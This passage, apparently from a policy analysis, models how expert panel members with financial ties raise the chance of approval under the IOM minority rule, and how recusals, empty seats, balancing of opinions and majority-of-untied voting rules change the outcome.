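The Institute of Medicine's minority rule would allow four tied members on this panel and forbid five. Four members cannot approve a safeguard by themselves, so at least one member without ties has to agree. But four tied members are still enough to turn a panel that would usually refuse into one that usually approves. The rule leaves most of the bias in place because each tied member adds five or six percentage points to the chance of approval, with no extra jump when tied members become a majority.

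The assumed gap between 0.45 and 0.65 is wide. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* found an odds ratio of 1.49 for members with ties only to the sponsor. That ratio would give tied members here a probability of 0.55, and four of them would raise the panel's chance of approval to 49% instead of 60%. The model also assumes a close decision. If members without ties each approved with probability 0.80, a panel made up only of them would approve 98% of the time, so adding members with ties could hardly change the result. This may be why removing conflicted votes rarely changed the outcome at FDA meetings.

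Assuming that members vote independently probably understates the effect of ties. If four tied members argued well enough to raise each colleague's probability of voting to approve from 0.45 to 0.50, the chance of approval would rise from 60% to 66%. Limiting the number of tied members does not address this influence, or that of a tied chair who controls the agenda.

Replacing the tied members might not bring the approval rate back to 38% either. If the four replacements knew less about the subject and each approved with probability 0.55, the panel would approve 49% of the time. Cooper and Golec's results suggest this is a real possibility.

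Empty seats and recusals can have a larger effect than bias. The next table shows the model's results for the panels from the twelve-candidate case, assuming that no voter has ties.

| Panel voting on A | Members voting | Approval if five votes are needed | Approval by a majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine seats | 9 | 38% | 38% |
| Graded rules | 7 | 15% | 39% |
| Strict rules | 6 | 7% | 26% |

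When the number of votes needed is fixed, as on the EU panel, missing members have the same effect as votes against. Requiring only a majority of those voting almost removes this problem for a panel of seven. It helps less with six, because approval then needs four votes and a three-three split counts as a refusal. Officials should therefore try to have an odd number of voters on each item.

The model also gives some support to balancing opinions. Suppose two members vote to approve with probability 0.65, two with probability 0.25, and the other five with probability 0.45. The panel approves 37% of the time, almost the same as a panel with no leanings. Officials could try to balance shareholders in the same way, but they would have to find members with equal and opposite financial interests, and the public would see four members with money at stake.

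A drafter who wants to let tied experts vote can also require approval from a majority of the members without ties. With four tied members, at least three of the other five would then have to agree. This lowers the chance of approval from 60% to 37%, close to that of a panel with no ties. Tied members could still sway their colleagues in the discussion, so for a verdict on a named developer it remains safer to hear them as witnesses.
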